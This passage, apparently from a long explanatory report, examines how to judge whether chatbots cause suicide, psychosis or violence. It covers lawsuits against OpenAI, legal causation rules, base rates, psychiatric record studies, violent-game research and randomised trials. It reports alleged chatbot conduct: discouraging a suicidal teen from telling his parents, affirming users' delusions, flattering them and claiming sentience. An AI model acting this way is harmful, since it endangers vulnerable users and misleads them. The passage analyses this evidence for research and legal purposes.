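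OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from the same logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the chats shows it did not cause his death. The filing also cites Raine telling the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in the account data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The counts may differ only because OpenAI and the Post defined a warning differently, much as researchers found many ways to score the same noise blasts.

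None of these totals measures an effect. A chatbot that urges a suicidal user to get help in every reply will also mention suicide more often than the user does. Selective quotation is another problem. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted only selected portions of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed.

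Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are good evidence that ChatGPT did not start them, but much weaker evidence that it played no part in his death, because most people who think about suicide never die by it, and a product could raise the risk in this group. The exchange in which the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his parents bears most directly on whether he would have lived without the chatbot, since he might otherwise have told them. Nobody can know whether he would have, or whether telling them would have saved him.

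Timing matters more in the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His father alleges that the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, and that the chatbot then introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts to it in late March. If the logs show this order, the chatbot's statements came early enough to have contributed. But Mathias may have had suicidal thoughts long before he typed them, and he may have sought out a book about enduring hardship because he was already in despair.

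OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment on these suits. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company argued that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Флорида звинувачує OpenAI*, describes a criminal investigation by Florida's attorney general into allegations that ChatGPT advised the suspect in the April 2025 Florida State University shooting on his choice of weapon. OpenAI replied that the chatbot only provided information already widely available online. Investigators could test this claim about marginal risk by entering the suspect's questions into a search engine. OpenAI's reply doesn't address the separate allegation, in a woman's federal suit, that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denies any duty to warn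 in that case and argues that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans. That defence concerns responsibility and would be the same whether or not the chatbot had influenced him.

Sometimes only part of the log is public. Much of what is known about Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats comes from videos he posted himself, so he chose what others would see. His mother's estate is suing OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), it alleges that he was already mentally unstable when he encountered a new version of ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment". The estate is therefore claiming that the chatbot made an existing illness more dangerous, but a log that starts after he became ill cannot show how he would have behaved without the chatbot.

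Other records can narrow these gaps. In a psychological autopsy, researchers reconstruct a suicide from documents and interviews. For a chatbot case, they might draw on the following sources.

| Question the log leaves open | Records that could help |
|---|---|
| Did the suicidal thoughts or delusions begin before the chatbot use? | Medical notes, diaries, messages to friends |
| Could the person have found the same information elsewhere? | Search history, and a repeat of the same searches |
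| Did the chatbot replace contact with other people? | Calls and messages before and after heavy use began |
| Did a particular reply change the plan? | Drafts, purchases and messages dated before and after the reply |

### General and specific causation

Courts that hear claims about drugs and chemicals distinguish general causation, which is whether the product can cause this kind of harm in anyone, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in this person. A plaintiff normally has to prove both. A chat log is mainly evidence of specific causation, although it can make general causation more plausible by revealing a mechanism.

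Judges decide which scientific experts a jury may hear. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges may ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has passed peer review, how often the method errs, and whether other scientists accept it. In California's state courts, under the 2012 decision in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, judges must exclude expert opinions that are speculative or unsupported by the material the expert cites. Federal courts have often refused to accept case reports alone as proof of general causation.

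To show specific causation, meaning that a product harmed a particular person, experts usually list the possible causes and try to rule out all but the product. The parties therefore argue over what else in the plaintiff's life might have caused the harm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that, in the trials over social media and teenagers' mental health, the two sides argued about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. In a suicide case, the list might include depression, bullying, alcohol and an earlier attempt. Ruling causes out works poorly when several act together, which is common in suicide.

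Under California's standard jury instruction, a product can be a "substantial factor" in a death without being the only cause, but not if the same harm would have happened anyway. The jury therefore has to decide whether the death would have happened without the product, but its answer only has to be more likely than not.

Some courts have turned that standard into a number. If an exposure multiplies the risk by RR, the share of exposed cases that would not have occurred without it is

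*probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR*

The probability that the product caused a particular case exceeds 50% only when the risk ratio exceeds 2. In the earlier example, a risk ratio of 1.1 meant 140 additional suicides a year among ten million users. That would bring the total to 1,540, so the probability that the product caused any given suicide is 9%. No family could prove its case from the average, even though the product would cause 140 deaths a year.

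Epidemiologists object that the formula can underestimate the probability of causation. If a chatbot prevents as many suicides as it causes, the risk ratio is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even for the deaths the chatbot caused. Details of the case can also justify a higher or lower probability than the average. Causation is more likely if the chat log contains repeated encouragement of suicide than if it contains homework help, but no one has the data to say how much more likely.

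### Where the lawsuits stand

By early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

Most of the private suits are in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge there granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them in February 2026. By December the group had grown to 33. According to Focal News, one of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield it from strict product liability. Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation and on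 the facts of each case.

The rulings so far concern earlier stages of litigation. In a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old, a judge let most of the family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Judges at that stage assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the judge did not find that the chatbot caused the death. In April 2026 a federal judge also allowed a suit by Soelberg's estate to proceed. As Courthouse News reported, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because of a similar case in state court, and the ruling dealt with that overlap.

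Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and in September it asked the court to stop the company from developing new models (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, assisting with or failing to discourage suicide and violence, and giving dangerous medical advice. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate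 protections.

A state can often win penalties for misleading claims without proving that the product injured a particular person. If OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while knowing of serious risks, it may have broken consumer protection law even if the suicide rate never changed. A win or loss for the states would therefore be weak evidence about whether chatbots cause suicide.

### Why counts need denominators

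Whether 33 lawsuits is a large number depends on how many there would be if chatbots had no effect. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI. At the global rate, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,500 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. The true figure depends on users' ages and countries. At the American rate of about 14 per 100,000, it would be 126,000 a year.

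If one in ten of these 90,000 people told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, they would leave 9,000 disturbing transcripts a year, even if no reply had ever made a difference. The next table keeps this share and adds two other possibilities.

| Effect of chatbots on users' suicide rate | Suicides a year | Transcripts that mention suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower it by 5% | 85,500 | 8,550 |
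| None | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Raise it by 5% | 94,500 | 9,450 |

The first and last rows differ by 9,000 deaths a year, but a journalist or lawyer who saw a few dozen transcripts could not tell which row was true. Nor do 33 suits among 900 million users prove that the risk is tiny, because most bereaved families never sue and many may never see the logs.

Individual cases also show harms more often than benefits, because no one sues over a death that a chatbot prevented, and news outlets rarely report it. Even the user may not know that the chatbot made the difference.

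Reported cases of psychosis among chatbot users also need to be compared with the number expected without chatbots. Reviews of studies from many countries estimate roughly 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, or about 270,000 among a billion users. Many of these people will talk to a chatbot while they are becoming ill, and some will have delusions about it, just as earlier patients had delusions about radio and television. Someone who believes that ChatGPT is conscious and has chosen them for a mission might have developed a different delusion if ChatGPT did not exist.

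### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. *A teenager started by asking AI for help with his homework* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI put the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares equalled about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

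In its February 2026 update, the company reported more users but gave no new percentages. If the percentages had stayed the same, the weekly totals would have risen to 1.35 million and 630,000 solely because there were more users.

These figures measure prevalence, or how common something is in a group. They would be high if ChatGPT made people suicidal, but reverse causation could produce the same numbers, even if the chatbot helped most people who turned to it. In national surveys, about 5% of American adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in danger. The survey figure and OpenAI's aren't directly comparable, because one covers thoughts people report over a year and the other covers signs a company detects in a week. Even a perfectly matched comparison would be confounded in the ways already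 described.

To estimate an effect, OpenAI would have to compare similar users who received different replies. It took a step toward this in October 2025, when it reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses in sensitive conversations. That result doesn't show how the change affected users.

The prevalence figures are still useful for planning. They show that a safeguard would reach more than a million people in a typical week, and that OpenAI has enough at-risk users to test it. They also give the company a reason to act before anyone settles the causal question, since a person who mentions a plan for suicide needs a good reply whatever led to the plan.

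### What case reports do well

Drug regulators face a similar problem. They collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, knowing that many of the patients would have fallen ill anyway. They use the reports to find possible harms that deserve a proper study, which they call signals.

Cases can be persuasive on their own when the harm is otherwise very rare. In 1961 the Australian doctor William McBride reported severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. Such defects were so unusual that a cluster of them was hard to explain by chance. Suicide and psychosis are far too common for the same reasoning to show that chatbots cause them.

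The antidepressant fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, is a closer parallel. In 1990 the psychiatrist Martin Teicher and two colleagues described six patients who developed intense suicidal thoughts after they started taking it. The patients already had depression, which could have caused the thoughts. The next year, the psychiatrists Anthony Rothschild and Carol Locke reported on three people who had made serious suicide attempts while on the drug and then took it again under supervision. All three became severely restless, as they had before, and said the restlessness made them feel suicidal. The restlessness eased when they stopped the drug or took another medicine to counter it.

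Pharmacologists call it a positive dechallenge when symptoms improve after a patient stops taking a drug, and a positive rechallenge when they return after the patient restarts it. Both are persuasive because each patient serves as their own comparison. The Naranjo scale, a 1981 questionnaire for judging suspected drug reactions, gives one point for a positive dechallenge, two for a positive rechallenge, and two if no other cause could explain the symptoms. A reaction that scores at least nine out of 13 counts as definite.

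The three fluoxetine cases were evidence for a mechanism, but they could not show how often it occurred or whether the drug prevented more suicides than it caused. Randomised trials gave part of the answer. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration combined 24 trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents, and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. Later analyses found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour in adults over 24, and a decrease in those 65 and older.

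This approach suits delusions linked to chatbots better than suicides, because the person survives and may stop and resume use. In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later, while she was again using chatbots intensively.

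This looks like a rechallenge, but by then she had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants, which can themselves cause psychosis. She had also been short of sleep before the first episode. The chatbot may have contributed both times, but we cannot separate its effect from those of the drugs and the lost sleep.

Allan Brooks believed that he had discovered a world-changing formula, and ChatGPT agreed with him. He gave up the belief after another chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him that it was almost certainly false. His case suggests that ChatGPT's agreement helped to sustain the belief, and that a sceptical reply can help to end such a belief. It is weaker evidence about how the belief began.

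Larger collections of cases add detail about the mechanism. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* examined nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm and found that chatbots' claims to be sentient were more common in longer conversations. Developers could test, for example, whether limiting conversation length reduces those claims. The study is weak evidence of how often chatbots cause delusions, because the researchers recruited people who already believed they had been harmed. The 185 reports described earlier have the same limitation. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to start from a defined group of users or patients, as studies of linked health records do.

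Collections of cases also tend to mix illnesses that began during chatbot use with existing illnesses that got worse. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions. A safeguard for people with a known diagnosis might have helped him but would not have covered Brooks.

### Incident databases

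Several organisations now keep public lists of AI incidents, including documented criminal uses. These lists draw heavily on press coverage, so a death that leads to a lawsuit is far more likely to appear than one that does not. A rising number of entries may reflect more harm, more users, more lawsuits or more interest from journalists.

The entries can also present allegations as facts. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, begins with an AI-generated summary that attributes the claims to the plaintiffs. But its explanation of why the case qualifies as an incident describes ChatGPT's use as "directly linked" to multiple suicides. A count of confirmed cases that included such entries would therefore include unproven accusations.

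Several reports can also describe the same case. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6892* is OpenAI's statement about the Raine suit, filed under the same incident as other coverage of Raine's death. Counting reports instead of incidents would therefore count his death several times. The evidence can also become circular. Sizov notes that Florida's 83-page complaint relies largely on news articles and other public reports, and press coverage of that complaint can then enter a database as a new report.

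Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare reports across drugs instead. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one drug's reports that mention a given reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs. In an invented example for AI, 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot concern delusions, or 20%, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about other software, or 5%. The ratio is 4, which would be a reason to investigate. If news coverage then prompts 40 more people to report delusions involving that chatbot, the share rises to 80 of 240 and the ratio to 6.7, even though the risk to users hasn't changed.

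Databases would be more useful if each entry recorded the model version, the dates of use, any earlier illness, what happened when use stopped, and whether an independent reviewer had read the full log. Developers could supply the missing denominator by publishing how many people used each version, by age and country.

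## Comparing people who are exposed with people who are not

Once researchers have a denominator, they can compare how often users and non-users of a product come to harm. These studies are observational, meaning the researchers don't decide who uses the product. Observational studies can follow real illness or violence for years, which few experiments can do. But confounding and reverse causation are hard to avoid, because people choose their own exposure. A teenager who often gets into fights may prefer violent games, and a lonely person may be more likely to open a chatbot.

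Such self-selection occurs among chatbot users. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, 35% of respondents used AI at least one day in a typical week to discuss or manage mental health concerns. Those with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of doing so (the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't). People who had seen a counsellor were also more likely to use AI this way.

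### Three ways to compare

A cross-sectional study measures exposure and outcome at the same time. Researchers can adjust only for characteristics they have measured, in effect comparing people of the same age, sex and income. They usually cannot tell whether the exposure or the outcome came first.

A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly. Researchers can then take teenagers who were equally aggressive last year and check whether those who played more violent games are more aggressive now. This deals with the simplest form of reverse causation, but lasting differences between people can still bias the results. For example, a boy with a violent father may choose violent games and also grow more aggressive each year.

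Within-person comparisons test whether a person's behaviour changes when their exposure changes. Suppose Tom usually plays games rated 4 out of 5 for violence and scores 30 on an aggression questionnaire, while Ben usually plays games rated 1 and scores 20. Comparing the two boys shows an association between violent games and aggression. If Tom then spends six months on games rated 5 and still scores 30, and Ben moves up to 3 and still scores 20, there is no association within either boy. Tom's temperament and upbringing cannot bias this comparison, because they stayed the same. Something that changes both the games he plays and his behaviour can still bias it, such as new friends who like shooting games and get into fights.

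To separate the two kinds of association, many researchers use a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits each score into the average for everyone at that time, the person's own stable level, and a temporary departure from that level. The model then links the departures over time:

*next departure in aggression = a × current departure in aggression + b × current departure in game violence + error*

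If b is positive, teenagers who play violent games more than they usually do are later more aggressive than they usually are. A second equation swaps the two variables to estimate whether a rise in aggression leads teenagers to play violent games more.

### British teenagers and their carers

In many surveys, teenagers rated both the violence of their games and their own aggression, so those who liked to give shocking answers could be enough to create a correlation. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) avoided this problem by using other people's ratings for both. The study was also a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish before anyone knew the results.

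In this study, 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 named the three games they had played most in the past month and estimated their playing time. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study checked whether each game had a violence badge in the European rating system. Carers answered five questions about conduct, such as whether the adolescent often fought with or bullied other children.

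Time spent on violent games correlated at 0.078 with carers' reports of aggressive behaviour. Adjusting for gender and the adolescents' self-reported aggressive tendencies reduced this to 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.10). The sample was large enough to give a better than 99% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, roughly what earlier research had led Przybylski and Weinstein to expect. They also found no threshold beyond which more play was associated with more aggression, and two other ways of coding violent content gave similar results.

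*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data by other researchers, did find an association. It attributes the original result to poor measures and to overcontrol, which means adjusting for something that is part of the effect. If violent games give adolescents a more aggressive character, which then leads to fights, comparing only adolescents who are equally aggressive in character hides the effect. But if adolescents who are already aggressive choose violent games, the adjustment is necessary. A survey taken at one time cannot show which is true.

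Overcontrol cannot explain the whole disagreement, though, because even the unadjusted correlation of 0.078 has a confidence interval of only about 0.01 to 0.15, well below 0.20. The reanalysis therefore also depended on a new way of scoring exposure to violence. In the dissertation *Media effects research*, Miles-Novelo (2022) had found an association in these data after collecting new ratings of the games. Both reanalyses came after the original result was public, so the new scoring needs to be tested on new data.

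### One Czech dataset, two conclusions

In *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024) used the within-person model on 3,010 Czech adolescents, aged 11 to 16 at the start. They surveyed them four times, six months apart, from June 2021 to December 2022. Participants named up to three games they played most, and the most common answer was Minecraft. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, had rated 474 of the titles for violence on a scale from 0 to 5, and two trained raters scored most of the rest. Each participant's exposure score was the rating of their most violent game. The questionnaires covered physical and verbal aggression, cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings).

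Adolescents who generally played more violent games were generally more physically aggressive (r = 0.24). Within individuals, none of the 12 estimated effects of violent games on later aggression or empathy was statistically significant, and the three for physical aggression were −0.02, −0.08 and 0.06. The results in the other direction were mixed. A rise in physical aggression at the first survey preceded less violent games at the second, but a rise at the third preceded more violent games at the fourth, mainly among younger participants. The team concluded that aggressive adolescents may prefer violent games without the games making them more aggressive.

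These null results do not rule out a large effect. The estimate of 0.06 has a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.16, and 0.12 is already large by the team's benchmarks.

Teng and Bushman (2026) reanalysed the public data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*. They also found that players of violent games were more aggressive than other adolescents, and called the association strong. Within individuals, however, greater exposure to violent games was associated with less aggression, and with lower cognitive empathy afterwards. The Czech team replied in June 2026 with *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel). Much of the dispute is about how to score exposure, whether effects should be equal over time, and whether to study differences between people or changes within them.

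Teng and Bushman objected to counting only the most violent game each participant played, and used a score based on average violence and playing time. This was a reasonable objection, because under the original score someone who plays Grand Theft Auto for ten minutes a week has the same exposure as someone who plays it every evening. Lacko and colleagues replied that the alternatives also give odd results. Adding up the ratings puts someone who plays games rated 1, 2 and 2 above someone who plays a single game rated 4, and averaging them puts someone who plays games rated 5, 5 and 1 below that single-game player. Lacko and colleagues hadn't asked how long participants played each game, so weighting by time would mix violent content with total time spent gaming.

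They then reran the model with the maximum, the total, the average, and the average multiplied by time. Some results changed, mostly between the third and fourth surveys, but no version consistently showed that violent games raised aggression or lowered empathy. Lacko and colleagues also found apparent errors in the score that Teng and Bushman had used. For example, one participant's games had ratings of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the reanalysis data gave 4. Replacing the original score with a correctly calculated alternative changed whether four or five of 105 effects were significant, while replacing it with Teng and Bushman's score changed nine. Lacko and colleagues could not explain the discrepancies because they did not have the code behind that score.

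The second choice was whether to use time constraints, which force an effect to be the same from each survey to the next. Constraints make the estimate more precise if the effect is steady, but hide the variation if it isn't. Lacko and colleagues (2024) left them out because a standard test showed that they made the model fit significantly worse (p = 0.023). That decision is debatable, because the published figures imply that the model with constraints had the better AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

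Violent games predicted lower cognitive empathy in Teng and Bushman's model, which constrained some of the effects. According to the reply, by their own criteria, the better model was the one with every effect constrained, in which that result was no longer significant. The result also disappeared when the Czech team accounted for participants' aggression at the first survey.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is over which comparison matters. Teng and Bushman argue that a study of adolescents observes them midway through a long process. If years of violent games had already made some of them more aggressive, that harm would appear as a stable difference between people, which the within-person estimates leave out. Lacko and colleagues reply that a stable difference doesn't show what caused it. They add that if harm accumulated, the pattern should differ between older and younger adolescents,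 and neither team found that it did.

They also accuse Teng and Bushman of protecting a theory from the evidence. According to the General Aggression Model, repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, which makes aggression more likely. Teng and Bushman suggested that the fall in aggression within individuals might be catharsis, a release of aggressive feelings through play, but supporters of the model, including Bushman, have long rejected catharsis. If a rise, a fall and no change in aggression can all be counted as support for the model, no study could refute it.

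Teng and Bushman are right that the within-person results can't exclude harm done before the study began. But the correlation between people doesn't show that such harm occurred, because it would look the same if aggressive children had chosen violent games. To find out, researchers would have to start with children who don't yet play. Neither team found that more violent games made these adolescents more aggressive six months later.

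Missing data limits both analyses. Only 1,052 of the original participants took part in the fourth survey. Lacko and colleagues got similar results when they handled the missing data in other ways, but all of those methods assume that the recorded data account for who dropped out. If the adolescents who were becoming most aggressive stopped answering, both teams could have missed an effect.

### Checking for hidden confounding

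Researchers can look for confounding with a negative control, a comparison in which the suspected cause could not have had an effect. For example, they could check whether today's heavy chatbot users were already more depressed than other people in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If they were, at least part of any current association comes from who becomes a heavy user.

The British data allow a rough check of the same kind. If violent content caused the aggression, time spent on violent games should predict it better than time spent on games in general. But aggressive behaviour correlated less with time on violent games (0.078) than with time on all games (0.111) or with agreement with the statement "I spend a lot of time playing video games" (0.25). The weak raw association may therefore have more to do with being a keen gamer than with violent content, although time on all games includes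 time on violent ones. A negative control can also miss confounding that affects only the main comparison, so passing the check does not rule it out.

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the researchers' own choices. A team lists every defensible way to score the exposure and outcome, choose the adjustments and build the model, then runs all the combinations and plots the estimates in order of size. Lacko and colleagues' reruns are a small version of this. Four exposure scores, two ways of handling time and three sets of adjustments would give 24 estimates. If nearly all of them agree, the conclusion does not depend on one convenient choice. But if nobody measured violence at home, all 24 could still be wrong in the same direction.

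The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away an association. For a risk ratio (RR) above 1,

*E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))*

For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.37. To explain the whole association, an unmeasured factor would have to be at least 2.37 times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people and multiply the risk of the outcome by at least 2.37, beyond the effects of the factors already adjusted for. If one of these links is weaker, the other has to be stronger.

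Whether an E-value of 2.37 is reassuring depends on which confounders are plausible. It is not very reassuring in a study of depression, because people who have been depressed before are far more likely than others to be depressed now. The E-value is not the probability that a result is true, and no cut-off makes a result safe. The calculation also leaves out reverse causation and measurement error.

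### Surveys of chatbot users

The largest of the recent surveys is Perlis, Gunning and colleagues' *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). In spring 2025 the team surveyed 20,847 adults, of whom 10.3% used AI at least daily. Among daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other background characteristics, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of these symptoms.

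The difference in depression scores was small. On a 27-point scale, people who used AI daily scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI use were harmful, heavier use might be expected to show a larger difference. The estimates don't show this pattern, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. Adjusting for social media use changed the results little. Personal use was significantly associated with symptoms, but work and school use were not.

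An odds ratio of 1.29 for such a common outcome corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.2 and an E-value of about 1.7. Suppose a history of depression makes current depression five times as likely. That history could explain the entire association if it were only about 26% more common among daily users. Perlis and colleagues had no data on earlier diagnoses. They acknowledge that their results are equally consistent with AI use worsening depression, depression leading people to use AI, or neither. The association with personal use fits either of the first two explanations, since a depressed person may seek out a chatbot for company or advice.

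*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms. It did find tiny associations between symptoms and what students used AI for, with standardised coefficients below 0.1 in size. Students who used AI to search for information or translate had fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing help, programming or companionship had more. The association was weaker for companionship than for writing help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that emotional attachment to chatbots is the main danger. Reverse causation could explain the whole pattern if struggling students ask for more help with their essays and look for someone to talk to.

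### What psychiatric records add

Health records avoid some of the problems of self-report, because a clinician has assessed the patient. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched patients' records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for terms such as ChatGPT. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports the results. Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, the team classified 28, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot appeared to have worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases, and it rarely appeared to have started the symptoms.

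Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, which confirms that AI can become the subject of a delusion without chatbot use. Of the chatbot users, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of the patients with no recorded use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them. Age could also explain the difference, because first episodes usually come in early adulthood and younger people use chatbots more.

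The timing is also ambiguous. Of the 28 chatbot cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering and agreeing with its users. But that period covers more than half of the study, and many more people were using chatbots by then. Clinicians had probably also become more likely to ask about them. To test whether GPT-4o explains the timing, researchers would need to know which model each patient used and how many other patients used it without becoming ill.

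Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark took a similar approach in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. They had records from roughly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Futurism. PsyPost reports that they searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, or 0.07% of all the patients. That is about five times the share at Vanderbilt, but the Danish team counted other harms as well as psychosis.

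Such notes became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, told NR Times that greater staff awareness probably explained part of the increase. He also believes that many cases go unrecorded. In Aarhus University's announcement, he argued that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That may be sensible clinical advice, given how readily chatbots agree with delusions, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that these patients would have stayed well without chatbots.

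Neither percentage is the risk to a chatbot user, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots. Clinics could find out by asking every patient the same questions about chatbot use at each visit, whether or not their symptoms involve AI. Researchers could then compare each patient's relapses during periods of heavy and light use, and check whether symptoms had begun to worsen before use increased. Even then, a run of sleepless nights could lead to both heavier use and a relapse.

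## Randomising people's access to a model

Random assignment solves this problem because whether someone uses a chatbot depends on chance rather than on how well they have been sleeping. In a large enough randomised controlled trial (RCT), each group contains about the same share of people who sleep badly, drink too much or have just lost a job, even if nobody measured those things.

An experiment with social media showed how much random assignment matters. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid thousands of people to stop using one of the two platforms. They also estimated the effect without randomising, by comparing different users and by following the same users over time. Both methods gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

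### What researchers can ethically assign

Researchers may not instruct a chatbot to encourage suicide in half of its users. The usual ethical standard for a trial is equipoise, meaning experts are uncertain which group will do better. This standard is easiest to meet when every group gets something people already use, or when the trial removes a possible danger.

| Chance decides | Example | Main ethical problem |
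|---|---|---|
| Access | Some users give up chatbots for two weeks | They may lose a source of help |
| Style of conversation | Replies are warm or formal | Warm replies may foster dependence |
| A safeguard | Some suicidal users reach a human counsellor | The others go without a protection that may work |
| A usage limit | Some accounts have a cap of 30 minutes a day | A user in crisis may hit the cap |
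| Encouragement | Some users get a message suggesting a break | Little, since users can ignore it |

Safeguards are the hardest case for randomisation. A company already confident that a safeguard prevents suicides has no good reason to withhold it. But if the safeguard relies on counsellors and there are too few for everyone, a lottery is a fair way to decide who gets one first, and the people still waiting form a comparison group.

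### People who don't do as they are told

Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for the first week only. In the last five weeks, 15% to 20% of the six-week group still used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control group.

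It is tempting to drop the people who gave in, but they may be lonelier than those who held out, and without them the groups would no longer be comparable. An intention-to-treat analysis therefore compares everyone according to the group chance put them in, whatever they went on to do. It estimates the effect of the offer. To estimate the effect of staying off, researchers divide by the difference the offer made to use:

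*effect of staying off = difference in outcome between the assigned groups / difference in use between them*

Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left because of the offer. The offer cut use by about 87%, so the intention-to-treat effect was about 0.052. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041, but this was not statistically significant after the team adjusted for the many other outcomes it tested. Averaged over both platforms, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy often instead of sometimes.

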